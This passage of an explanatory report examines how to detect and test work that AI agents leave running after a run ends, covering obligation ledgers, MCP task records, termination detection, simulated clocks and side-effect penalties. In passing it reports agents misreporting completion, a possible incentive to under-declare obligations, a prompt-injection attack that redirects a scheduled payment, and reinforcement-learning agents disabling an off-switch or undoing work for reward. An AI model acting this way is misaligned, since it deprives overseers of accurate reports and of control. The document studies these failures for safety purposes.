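A checker can test all four on Monday if it can also see the shop's staff list and permission records. Passing them doesn't make the refund more likely to be right, because an agent that refunds the wrong customer can still fill in every field correctly. The shop also has to check the refund itself.

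### How 2026 agent systems track obligations

Several agent systems from 2026 keep part of such a ledger, though none of their tests involves an effect that arrives days later.

**The authorisation audit.** Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent does what a person has approved and leaves alone what the person has refused. Their definition of pending is a subtraction:

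pending = actions authorised by the latest decision − actions completed

If a person approves action A and rejects action B, the agent must finish A and must not do B. The audit measures the two separately, because an agent that does nothing avoids B but leaves A unfinished.

In each of 100 test situations built on τ-bench's shop tools, three models each handled one approval and one rejection. They completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 rejected actions. In one failure, the model cancelled the first of two approved orders and then asked again about the second. Some of the other failures were more defensible, such as a request for new consent after a price difference was discovered.

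The software around the model lost far more. CrewAI, a framework for running agents, saved a person's approval during a pause but in some workflows never rescheduled the approved step, so it dropped 336 of 672 approved actions. After Deng and colleagues repaired the scheduling code, all 672 went through. Storing an approval is therefore not enough to ensure that the action is carried out, because something also has to resume the work.

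Approvals can also become outdated. In a banking test on another framework, Agno, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the framework still made the approved transfer in all four cases for each model. A ledger entry for a future payment needs to record the payment's conditions as well as its deadline, so that someone can recheck the conditions before the money leaves.

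Deng and colleagues also gave the models a written ledger of consent and completed work, and each model then completed all 150 approved tasks. Without the ledger, GPT-6.1-Sol had completed 142 of them, but the improvement came from only a few tasks and wasn't statistically significant. Simply restating the approved action worked equally well for that model.

**TraceGrant.** Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, describe a security layer that turns a user's request into a contract and tracks each obligation under it. An obligation has one of four statuses:

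- PENDING: an earlier step has to come first.
- ACTIVE: the agent can work on it now.
- VERIFIED: acceptable evidence shows that it is complete.
- WAIVED: an exemption in the contract applies.

TraceGrant accepts an agent's claim to have finished only if every required obligation is VERIFIED or WAIVED. Liao and colleagues tested it on 126 cases, most of them with a planted fault such as a failed call, a changed argument or a premature claim of success. The full system accepted none of the false claims. A version that marked an obligation complete as soon as the call went out accepted 58.2% of them, and a version without the final check accepted all of them. This supports separating a call's acceptance from its effect in any ledger. On AgentDojo's harmless tasks, the success rate was lower with TraceGrant (80.7%) than without any defence (85.3%).

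None of the four statuses fits a refund that the agent has processed but the customer hasn't received. If the contract's evidence is the database status "processed", the obligation becomes VERIFIED on Monday and nobody checks whether the money arrives. If the evidence is the money's arrival, the obligation stays ACTIVE and the agent can't finish until Thursday. Liao and colleagues leave delayed effects and the transfer of authority to future work.

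*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei for agents that control devices. The system keeps a ledger of actions with unknown outcomes. If a robot puts an object in a cabinet but the sensor reading is missing, the entry for that action stays open. The agent may look again, but it may repeat the action only if evidence shows that the first attempt failed and the rules permit another. The agent can't remove the entry by changing its plan, and it can't declare the task complete while the entry is open.

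Li and colleagues prove that some of these entries can never be closed safely. Their argument is similar to the one about the two worlds with the same trace. If the agent can't tell whether an action succeeded, repeating it is harmful if it succeeded and necessary if it failed, so no controller can guarantee truthful completion claims, no duplicates and eventual success in both cases.

They compared ADF-EA with three alternatives in 17 simulated conditions, 14 of which allowed the task to be completed:

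| Method | Completions backed by adequate evidence | Commands that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| ToolGate, a published method | 9 of 14 | 10 |
| Verified Tool Calls, a published method | 12 of 14 | 14 |
| Every request passed straight on | 11 of 14 | 14 |

Li and colleagues wrote their own versions of the two published methods, and the conditions are variations on only three tasks. So the test is better evidence that the mechanism works as designed than of how often it would help. In three runs of a separate household simulation, evidence that an object was in place stayed unavailable. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents stopped with their tasks unfinished.

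In another test, ADF-EA treated a prohibition as a duty. One of six new tasks required a fact that was false at the start to stay false. ADF-EA searched for an action that would make the fact false, found none, and failed before the task began.

All three systems treat an open obligation as a sign that the task is incomplete. That is right for unfinished duties, but the support agent should be able to stop on Monday with the refund still open if someone has taken it over. ADF-EA comes closest to handling launched effects, because it keeps an uncertain action open and prevents it from being repeated. But Li and colleagues tested it only on actions that take effect immediately, and they acknowledge that slower, partial effects would need separate guarantees.

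### Effects that nobody declared

Checks on the ledger cover only the obligations entered in it, so an agent that declares none automatically satisfies the ownership property. If developers used this property as a training reward, an agent might learn to declare fewer obligations.

Barke and Murali (2026) similarly point out in *Agents as Software* that an event log can hide a violation by omitting an event. Suppose an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies to the email. If the log records only reading and sending, the agent appears to have behaved properly. In another of their examples, an agent hands a resource to a sub-agent, and the same run can break a rule in one log but not in another, depending on when the handover counts as a release. The ledger has the same difficulty with transfers, which is one reason to count them from when the new owner accepts.

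The shop can reduce the problem by having software make the entries instead of the agent. Each tool's description can list what a successful call leaves open, so that the software creates an entry whenever the agent schedules a refund or registers a webhook. If a description is incomplete, a developer can correct it once and the correction will apply to every future run. The shop can also block any tool whose delayed effects nobody has described. Barke and Murali discuss this kind of default for permissions. Blocking these tools would probably prevent some useful work as well as harmful actions.

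Even a carefully written list can have gaps. When Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant with 100 attacks designed by someone who knew how it worked, two succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to adjust a rent payment, and the attacker had planted new bank details in the landlord's notice. The contract required proof for the payment's identifier and amount but not for the optional recipient field. The agent redirected the scheduled payment to the attacker, and TraceGrant verified that the change had gone through as authorised.

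General-purpose tools are even harder to describe. A refund tool does one thing, but a command line can start almost anything, including the two endless scripts that Ash left on its owner's server. No useful description could list everything a command line may leave behind, so finding those scripts requires inspecting the server. The email tool's description can list a delivery and a possible failure notice, but not what the customer will do after reading the email.

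## How can one tell whether a stopped agent has left work in progress?

The simplest way to look for leftover work, such as the two scripts that Ash left running, is to ask the agent. Many developers already depend on the agent's account. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists about a dozen agent frameworks in which the model's output helps determine whether a run continues or stops.

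They also tested how accurate such accounts are. They added a rule to *τ²-bench* requiring agents to end every message to the customer with a tag for the task's current stage, and compared the tags with the state of the simulated environment. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 12% of the time in between. GPT-6 Astra was right in every mid-task report, once the researchers removed some formatting that their software rejected, but in only 48% of its reports on completed tasks.

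Most wrong tags understated progress, but for the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 10–18% of the wrong tags at that stage claimed the task was complete. Even a correct tag describes only the customer's task, and an agent can truthfully report that task finished while a job it scheduled is still waiting to run. A checker therefore needs records that don't come from the model.

### The Tasks extension

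The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Normally the client, the software that makes calls for the agent, waits until the tool's server sends a result. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specifies an extension for slow calls, which works as follows:

1. The client calls a tool and declares that it supports tasks.
2. The server returns a handle instead of a result. The handle contains a task ID, a status, a retention period and a suggested interval between queries.
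3. The client polls the server, which means that it asks for the task's status at intervals.
4. When the task ends, the server includes the result or the error in its next reply.

The server may not return a handle until the task's record exists, so a handle in a log reliably points to something that a checker could look up at that moment. The record has one of five statuses:

- **working:** the server is processing the request;
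- **input required:** the server needs an answer from the client or its user;
- **completed:** the call has produced a result;
- **failed:** an error in the protocol stopped the call;
- **cancelled:** the request ended before completion because of a cancellation.

A completed task has not necessarily succeeded. If a refund tool returns "invalid account number", the task is completed because the call produced a result, even though that result contains an error.

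The server also chooses which calls become tasks. A payment server could immediately answer the refund request with "processed" and create no task, or it could keep a task in the working state until the money arrives on Thursday. The specification allows both, so finding no open task is weak evidence that nothing is in progress.

### From experiment to extension

Bansal and Chang (2025), in *Tasks*, proposed the feature in October 2025, and the November version of the protocol included it as an experiment. A redesign by Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, then moved it out of the core standard. The new version of the protocol went live on 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, compares the two designs in full. These differences from the November specification,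 Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), matter most for finding leftover work:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who turns a call into a task | The client asks for it | The server decides |
| Listing a client's tasks | Possible if the server supports it | Removed |
| Reply to a cancellation request | The task, with the status "cancelled" | A bare acknowledgement |
| Status if the work finishes anyway | Stays "cancelled" | Can become "completed" |

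The most useful feature for a checker would have been a list of tasks, but Chang and McCaffrey removed it because many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller, so a list could expose one customer's tasks to another. A checker now has to know each task's ID in advance. The specification advises clients to save the IDs in permanent storage, and a checker could read them from there. The saved IDs need protection because a server may accept an ID alone as proof that the caller is allowed access. An outside evaluator who receives the IDs might therefore be able to cancel tasks as well as look them up.

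### Cancelled and expired tasks

A cancellation request does not guarantee that the work stops. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the server has to acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". Chang and McCaffrey explain that in many systems a separate worker process determines whether and when a cancellation takes effect, so the server can't report the outcome immediately.

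The November design was more misleading on this point. It required the server to mark a task as cancelled before replying to a cancellation request, and to keep that status even if the work then finished. A checker could therefore see "cancelled" for a refund that the customer had received. In the July design, a task can still show "working" after the server acknowledges the request and later end as "completed", so a client that keeps polling can learn that the cancellation came too late.

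However, clients don't have to keep polling. The specification lets a client delete all its records of a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. If the client deletes the only copy of the ID, nobody on its side can look up what happened. Cancellation also doesn't reverse work already done. If a job meant to issue 40 refunds stops after 15, those 15 customers still get their money.

The server may also discard a task's record once the retention period has passed. The period runs from the task's creation, so a record can disappear while the work continues. Vaswani uses five minutes in a demonstration. With that setting, a server could delete the record of a task created at 10:02 any time after 10:07, even if the job runs for days. The server may mark the task as failed before deleting its record, so "failed" might mean only that the record has expired.

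A client that queries a deleted task may get the reply "task not found", which the server may also return for an ID that never existed. A server can avoid this by keeping task records longer or indefinitely. For the refund, the shop would need a server that keeps the record for at least three days, plus the time until somebody checks.

### What survives when an agent sleeps

A task record belongs to the tool's server, but agents also leave work on the platform that hosts them. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes agents that exist for months but run only occasionally. The platform removes an agent from memory after about two minutes without activity. A scheduled alarm, an email, a web request or a call from another agent can wake it. A crash or an update can interrupt the agent at any time.

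| Survives sleep and restarts | Does not survive |
|---|---|
| Stored schedules | Timers in the program's memory |
| Saved state and database records | Variables that the program has not saved |
| Checkpoints of recoverable jobs | Open requests to other services |

An open request that the agent loses may still take effect, as with any dropped connection.

When an agent goes to sleep, it loses its timers and unsaved variables, so a checker can find whatever remains of the agent's own unfinished work in storage. The stored schedules show what will wake the agent and when. An inactive agent can also have a partly finished job. The platform keeps a record of each recoverable job until the job finishes, and if something interrupts the job, the platform passes that record to the agent's recovery code when the agent next wakes.

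Deleting a schedule may not stop it permanently. The guide's sample agent sets up its daily 9:00 check in code that runs every time the agent starts, with an option that prevents duplicates. If an operator deletes the schedule but leaves that code unchanged, the agent will presumably create the schedule again the next time it starts.

### Has everything stopped?

Leftover jobs can start other jobs, which makes it harder to tell whether all the work has ended. Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. A computation spread over several programs has terminated when every program is idle and no messages are in transit between them.

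The problem is easy if one program handles every message. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents check parts of a computer program in parallel. Its coordinator stops when no messages remain and every agent is idle or out of budget. It also stops when every agent is out of budget, and then discards any remaining messages. *VERDICT* therefore uses a stricter test for whether an agent has finished properly. The agent must be idle, have no messages waiting and have discharged every obligation it tracks.

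Without a central coordinator, checking programs one at a time to see whether they are idle can give the wrong answer. Suppose a label job makes return labels and an email job sends them. At 10:02, a checker finds the email job idle. At 10:03, the label job starts the email job, and by 10:04 the checker finds the label job idle. Each job was idle when checked, so the checker concludes that all work has finished, but the email job is still running.

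Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solve this by counting acknowledgements. Each job has to acknowledge every message it receives, including the one that starts it, but not necessarily at once. Let C be the number of acknowledgements a job still owes, and D the number that other jobs still owe to it. A job may send an acknowledgement only if one of these conditions holds:

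- C > 1;
- C = 1 and D = 0, and the job has no more messages to send.

If a job owes several acknowledgements, it sends the one for the message that first woke it last.

Suppose the agent in the shop starts a refund job and a label job, and the label job starts the email job. The refund job counts as finished when the money arrives.

| Time | Event | Owed to the agent | Owed to the label job |
|---|---|---|---|
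| Monday, 10:02 | The agent starts the refund job and the label job | 2 | 0 |
| Monday, 10:03 | The label job starts the email job | 2 | 1 |
| Monday, 10:04 | The label job finishes its own work but has to wait | 2 | 1 |
| Monday, 10:08 | The email job sends the label and acknowledges | 2 | 0 |
| Monday, 10:08 | The label job acknowledges | 1 | 0 |
| Thursday, 9:30 | The money arrives and the refund job acknowledges | 0 | 0 |

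The method depends on the wait at 10:04. If the label job had acknowledged as soon as it finished its own work, the agent would have counted that branch as finished while the email was still unsent.

Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the agent's count of outstanding acknowledgements can't reach zero while any job is busy. A busy job has not yet sent its last acknowledgement to the job that first woke it. That job can't send its own last acknowledgement until it receives this one, and the same holds for each earlier job, back to the agent. These links can't form a circle, because a job is not waiting for any acknowledgements when it first wakes.

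They also prove that the count reaches zero once the work has ended. Suppose no job is allowed to send another acknowledgement. Each job then has C = 0, or C = 1 and D > 0, so its C is never greater than its D. The same is true of the agent, which owes nothing and so has C = 0. Each missing acknowledgement adds one to the C of the job that owes it and one to the D of the recipient, so the total of C over the agent and all the jobs equals the total of D. C must therefore equal D for each of them, which means the agent's D is 0.

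At 10:05, a checker using this method would find that two acknowledgements are missing, so work is still in progress. Because the agent has already stopped, the platform has to store the count of missing acknowledgements and receive the later ones. If the agent had set up a daily digest with no end date, the count would correctly stay above zero forever.

### Silence as evidence

Software testers use silence as a simpler sign that a program has finished. They call a system quiescent if it will produce nothing more until it receives new input. A ticket machine, for example, should do nothing until somebody presses a button. Testers can't watch a system forever, so they wait for a fixed time and treat continued silence as evidence of quiescence. This works for a program that always responds within that time, but a slower one can produce output after the tester stops watching.

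For an agent that sleeps between jobs, the timeout would have to be longer than its longest pause. After ten minutes of silence, a checker can't tell whether a Cloudflare agent has finished for good or will wake at 9:00 the next morning. The checker also has to decide whether an alarm counts as new input. If it does, the sleeping agent is quiescent even though it will soon send a digest. Otherwise the agent isn't quiescent, but the checker can't tell that from silence alone. Reading the stored schedules solves both problems for jobs on the platform.

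The two methods also err in opposite directions. If an acknowledgement is lost, the count stays above zero and the checker keeps waiting for work that has already ended. With a timeout, the checker may conclude that work has ended when it is only slow. When leftover work could cause serious harm, it is usually better to wait too long than to stop waiting too soon.

### Who will acknowledge?

Dijkstra and Scholten assume that the computation is finite and that every participant follows the rules. Some parts of an agent's environment could follow them. For example, a scheduler can detect and report when each job ends. Operating systems also report when programs end, and *Quine* (2026) uses this. It runs each agent as an ordinary process, whose exit notifies the agent that started it. An exit is a reliable acknowledgement only if the process first waits for everything it has started. On Unix-like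 systems, a background script can outlive the process that started it, and the system then assigns the script a new parent. A checker that follows parent-child links from the agent would miss that script.

Similarly, an MCP server can mark the label task as completed at 10:04, because it has produced a label, while the email job is still running. The completed status would be equivalent to a Dijkstra–Scholten acknowledgement only if the server waited for every job it had started, which the specification does not require.

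The method mostly fails outside the shop's own systems. The customer has no duty to report that she has read the email or posted the parcel. The warehouse may belong to another company, whose system can accept the webhook, reply immediately and then start jobs that the shop is never told about. The shop may wait forever if it counts the customer as a participant, but if it leaves her out, the count can reach zero while she is packing the coffee machine. The shop can still use the method to claim only that all jobs within its own systems have ended, but it then has to list separately whatever has left those systems.

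### An inventory at 10:05

A checker can combine these records into an inventory of leftover work. For the coffee-machine return, it might look like this:

| Where the checker looks | What it can list | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent platform's storage | Scheduled jobs and interrupted jobs | Jobs that these jobs will create |
| Tool servers, using saved task IDs | The status of each task | Tasks with lost IDs or deleted records, and slow work that never became a task |
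| The server's list of running processes | Programs running now | Which agent started them, and whether anyone still wants them |
| The payment service's schedule | The refund due on Thursday | Whether the bank will accept it |
| The mail provider's queue, if the shop has access | The unsent email | What the customer does after reading it |
| The shop's registered webhooks | The webhook for the returned goods | What the warehouse's system does when it fires |

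If the checker lists the running programs before it reads the schedule, a job that starts in between appears in neither. Reading the schedule first avoids this, because a job that has already left the schedule will either appear in the list of running programs or have finished.

The inventory is also more useful when compared with the obligation ledger, because the two come from different sources. The comparison can reveal running scripts that nobody recorded in the ledger, and promises in the ledger that no job or person will carry out. If the ledger shows a refund due on Thursday but the payment service has none scheduled, the shop can find the mistake on Monday.

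## How can a test find out what a finished run will still cause?

An inventory taken at 10:05 on Monday can show that a refund is due on Thursday, but not whether the customer will get it. A tester can wait until Thursday and check. To find out sooner, the tester can repeat the run in a simulation whose clock skips ahead, or use a model of the world to predict what will follow from Monday's state and compare that with what would have happened without the agent.

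### Waiting and inspecting again

The shop can take its inspection dates from the obligation ledger, starting with the refund on Thursday at 10:02. Waiting until those dates requires no model of the bank or the customer, and it is the only method that shows what happened after this run. But the tester finds any harm only after it has happened.

An inspection can also miss temporary effects. If a fault lasts six hours and the tester inspects once a day at a random time, the chance of seeing it is 25%. If the shop pays a duplicate refund on Tuesday and reclaims it on Wednesday, the account balance looks right on Thursday. A log of payments would show both the duplicate and the correction, so it is better evidence than the balance.

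Waiting to see what happens after a run doesn't show what the agent caused. Suppose 12 of 100 customers complain within a week of a return that the agent handled. Some of them would have complained anyway. To estimate the agent's effect, the shop can assign another 100 returns at random to human staff. If 9 of those customers complain, the best estimate is that the agent adds 3 complaints per 100 returns compared with staff, although a difference this small could easily be chance. The comparison gives an average over many runs, so it can't show whether the agent caused a particular complaint.

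### Moving a simulated clock forward

In a simulation, three days can pass in a few seconds. A common design keeps all future events in one queue, ordered by time:

1. Each part of the simulated world that has a delayed effect adds an event to the queue, such as "bank credits refund, Thursday 9:30".
2. When the agent waits or stops, the simulator sets the clock to the time of the earliest event and carries that event out.
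3. The event may add others. For example, a delivered email may lead the simulated customer to post her parcel.
4. The simulator continues until the queue is empty or the clock reaches the effect horizon.

The tester can then repeat the run and change what happens on Tuesday, so that the customer closes her bank account in one version and keeps it in the other. The simulation shows how the agent's work turns out in each case, but not what the real customer will do.

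The tester has to keep the simulated clock running after the agent's last action. If time passes only when the agent waits, the clock stops when the agent finishes, and a refund scheduled for later never comes due.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated clock to test agents over several weeks. Its eight tasks use recorded news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts. All the data date from after 1 March 2026, later than the known training cut-offs of the eight models tested, so the models could not remember what happened. The environment returns only information that was public at the simulated time, and the clock advances only when the agent waits.

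The agents decide for themselves when to act, using one of three mechanisms:

- **Sleep:** the agent names a duration and continues when it has passed.
- **Watcher:** the agent writes a program that monitors the data and returns control to the model when something relevant happens.
- **Cron:** the agent creates one-time or recurring jobs, each of which starts a short session.

The choice made a large difference on some tasks. On a task where agents had to raise an alert about news before a market price moved, GPT models scored about five points higher out of 100 with the watcher and cron mechanisms than with sleep. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents using sleep sometimes skipped entire days. On a forecasting task, however, cron did worse than sleep, because agents woke often and kept pushing their forecasts towards certainty.

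Some failures appeared only late in a run. One Claude Haiku agent would have passed a one-week test because it delivered a daily digest normally for a week, but it then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. Other failures began early and persisted. In a task about predicting popular Reddit posts, a Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs with wake-ups every six hours.

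Scores also varied widely between repeated runs with the same model and mechanism. On every task, this variation accounted for more of the differences than the choice of model or mechanism did. Jin and colleagues ran each configuration three to six times and warn against ranking individual combinations on that evidence. A developer who simulates a month only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a reliable agent.

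In *ReLiveGym*, an alert's score depends on what the market does afterwards, so the checker has to read the recording beyond the moment of the alert. But the recorded news and prices are the same whatever the agent does, so *ReLiveGym* mainly tests whether agents act at the right time, rather than what their actions cause.

The simulation also doesn't count the time a model takes to respond, so no simulated time passes while an agent spends two minutes on a decision. Jin and colleagues contrast this with Gaia2, an earlier benchmark in which agents use mobile apps. Gaia2 counts response time, but its tasks last only minutes to hours.

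### Schedules that do not produce the result

In a simulated home, an agent's actions change what happens next. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in an adapted version of SimuHome, a smart-home simulation in which conditions keep changing while the agent observes and reasons. Fifteen of the tasks had timing criteria. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, met every timing criterion on 10 of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both running in Codex, each did so on 8.

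With only 15 tasks, a difference of two is weak evidence of which configuration is better. The gap between these results and the average scores is more informative. The three configurations averaged between 92% and 95% on the SimuHome tasks overall, but each failed at least one timing criterion on a third or more of the timed tasks.

The agents in Claude Code and Codex often submitted a schedule, but at later checkpoints the device was not in the required state, or the room had not reached its target range by the deadline. With Hermes, another agent program, some agents never created the required schedule. With the agent program Pi, errors in calls to the model also interrupted some runs.

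A valid schedule can still fail. In an invented example, an agent has to warm a room from 17 °C to 21 °C by 18:00, using a heater that raises the temperature by 2 °C an hour. The agent schedules the heater for 17:00, so the room reaches only 19 °C by 18:00.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the scheduler accept the job? | Yes |
| Did the heater start at 17:00? | Yes |
| Was the room at 21 °C by 18:00? | No, it was at 19 °C |

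The heater should have started at 16:00. Only the last check reveals the mistake, and that check requires a simulation that models how fast the room warms up. Dai and colleagues conclude that agents have to create an action that can run, manage it while it is pending and verify its effect in time.

The same reasoning applies to reminders. If the support agent sets a reminder to check the refund on Thursday, a test should move the clock to Thursday and give credit for the check itself, because the reminder is only a means of getting it done.

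Proactivity-Gym extends this kind of test to work that nobody has explicitly requested. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents ten scenarios for it, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days. Events occur at scheduled times, the tools keep their state, and outcomes depend on what the agent has done. In one example, an agent prepares a new flight booking overnight, gets the simulated user's approval the next morning and then books the flight.

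Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and agent software and found that the agents had particular difficulty postponing work that competed with the user's own tasks. Scores for doing useful work correlated only weakly with scores for timing (r = 0.31), so testing an agent's competence is a poor way to measure its timing.

A simulation that replays real events can't show the consequences of the agent's actions, because the events don't change in response to them. A responsive simulation can show consequences, but only those its designers built in. Any simulated people in it may also react differently from real customers.

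### Comparing two futures

A simulation can show that a vase breaks on Wednesday, but not whether it would have broken without the agent. Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, addresses this by comparing two futures. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's task reward. The penalty measures how far the current state of the world deviates from a baseline, which can be one of three things:

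| Baseline | The current state is compared with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action |

The starting state is a poor baseline in a world that changes by itself. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. Agents trained to avoid losing options relative to the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have changed the world irreversibly. An agent whose baseline is inaction has no such incentive, since the diner eats the sushi in that baseline too.

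The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt and it falls off and breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline branches off from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too. The penalty is therefore zero at every step.

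An inaction rollout solves this. It is the sequence of states that follows if the agent does nothing from a given moment on. At each step, the method compares a rollout from the state after the agent's action with one from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues measure the difference by how many states the agent could still reach. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. Let x₀ be x itself, x₁ the state after one step of inaction, and so on. The rollout value of s is a weighted average of its reachability along the rollout:

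V_s(x) = (1 − γ) × [R(x₀; s) + γ R(x₁; s) + γ² R(x₂; s) + …]

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. If x is the state after the action, x′ the state after doing nothing instead, and N the number of possible states, the stepwise relative-reachability penalty is:

d(x; x′) = (1 ÷ N) × the sum over all states s of max(V_s(x′) − V_s(x), 0)

The maximum means that only losses count. A minimal version of the vase example has four states: on the table, at the first position on the belt, at the second position on the belt, and broken. The agent can return the vase to the table until it breaks. With γ = 0.9, the calculation for putting the vase on the belt is:

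1. If the agent does nothing instead, the vase stays on the table. All four states remain reachable forever, so each has a rollout value of 1.
2. If the agent puts the vase on the belt and then does nothing, the three states with an intact vase are reachable at steps 0 and 1 but not afterwards. Each has a rollout value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19.
3. The broken state is reachable throughout, so its value is 1 in both rollouts.
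4. The penalty is (3 × (1 − 0.19) + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.61.

Without rollouts the penalty would be 0, because right after the action the agent can still reach all four states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue these goals:

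penalty(s, a) = the sum over all goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the total reward for goal i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

This formula also underestimates delayed effects. In one example, an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seems to change little, and the penalty is only 1. Comparing with shutdown instead gives a penalty of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.996.

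With rollouts, the baseline agent does nothing at the second step either, and the comparison includes the shutdown. The version with rollouts behaved as intended in all five of the small grid worlds used as tests. The version that learned without a model or rollouts disabled the off-switch.

### The door and the vase

Even with rollouts, the stepwise comparison gives an agent no reason to prevent damage it has already set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues show this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) with an agent that has to go to a shop. The agent opens the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes an extra step.

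The stepwise comparison works as follows:

1. The agent opens the door. If it did nothing further, the vase would break. If it had stayed inside with the door closed, the vase would survive. The agent receives a penalty for the future breakage.
2. If the agent now walks to the shop, the vase breaks. But the comparison starts from the open door, and doing nothing there also leads to a broken vase. There is no further penalty.
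3. If the agent closes the door instead, the vase survives. This is better than the baseline, so again there is no further penalty, but the agent doesn't get the first one back.

The alternative is to compare the current state with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. In that world the agent is still at home and the vase is intact. Counting a broken vase as 1 and ignoring everything else, the penalties are:

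| | Opening the door | Walking to the shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, door left open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise, door closed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From the start, door left open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| From the start, door closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the stepwise comparison, closing the door takes time and does not reduce the penalty. If the measure penalises gains as well as losses, closing the door could even add a penalty, because the vase stays intact when the default is that it breaks. The comparison from the start uses the intact vase as its reference, so closing the door lowers the total penalty from 1 to 0.

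In this example, the baseline is the same as the starting state because nothing changes while the agent stays at home. In the sushi restaurant, the two differ because the sushi moves and the diner eats it even if the agent does nothing.

The future-tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues propose in the 2020 paper, includes the comparison with a baseline from the start. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later, where each task is to reach some state. If a task would take n steps from the agent's current state and m steps from the baseline state, it adds the discount factor γ raised to the larger of n and m. With γ = 0.9, a task that takes 5 steps from the baseline adds at most 0.59. It adds 0.43 if the agent now needs 8 steps, and nothing if the task requires a vase that the agent has broken.

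In the grid-world experiments, the exact version of the method avoided all measured side effects and left the sushi alone. A version that used a neural network to estimate the rewards was less reliable. In a puzzle with two boxes, this version caused 0.53 side effects per episode, compared with 2 for an agent without the extra reward. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, so only the approximation was feasible.

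### Objections to the comparisons

An agent penalized for making the world differ from one in which it never acted may have a reason to undo its own work. In another experiment in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. A customer-support agent with the same incentive might cancel a mistaken charge, get credit for it and then reinstate the charge.

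Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done, such as every moment the vase is intact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives three reasons to doubt this solution. A reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no single state that counts as done. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

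Doing nothing is a dangerous default in the middle of some actions. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty with inaction as its baseline would not penalise spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline spills it anyway. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where a rollout in which the agent does nothing after taking off can't include the agent's planned landing. They suggest simulating the agent's own future behaviour instead of inaction.

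This objection is much weaker for a run that has ended. Suppose the support agent replaces a return label by deleting the old one and then creating a new one. In a rollout that starts between the two calls, the customer has no label, but a rollout that starts at 10:04 includes the effects of both calls. After that, the agent does nothing more unless a stored schedule starts it again. If that might happen, the rollout has to include the later run, which means running the language model again, and the result may differ each time.

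**Effects after the simulation ends.** Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated the future only up to step 9. The exact length did not affect the results as long as the simulation covered the relevant events, but a tester has to know when those events occur.

A discounted sum has no fixed cut-off, but it gives very little weight to late effects. If one step is an hour and γ is 0.9, everything from 71 hours onwards gets 0.9⁷¹, or about 0.06%, of the total weight. The refund is due about 71 hours after the checker scores the run, so a failed refund would barely change the penalty.

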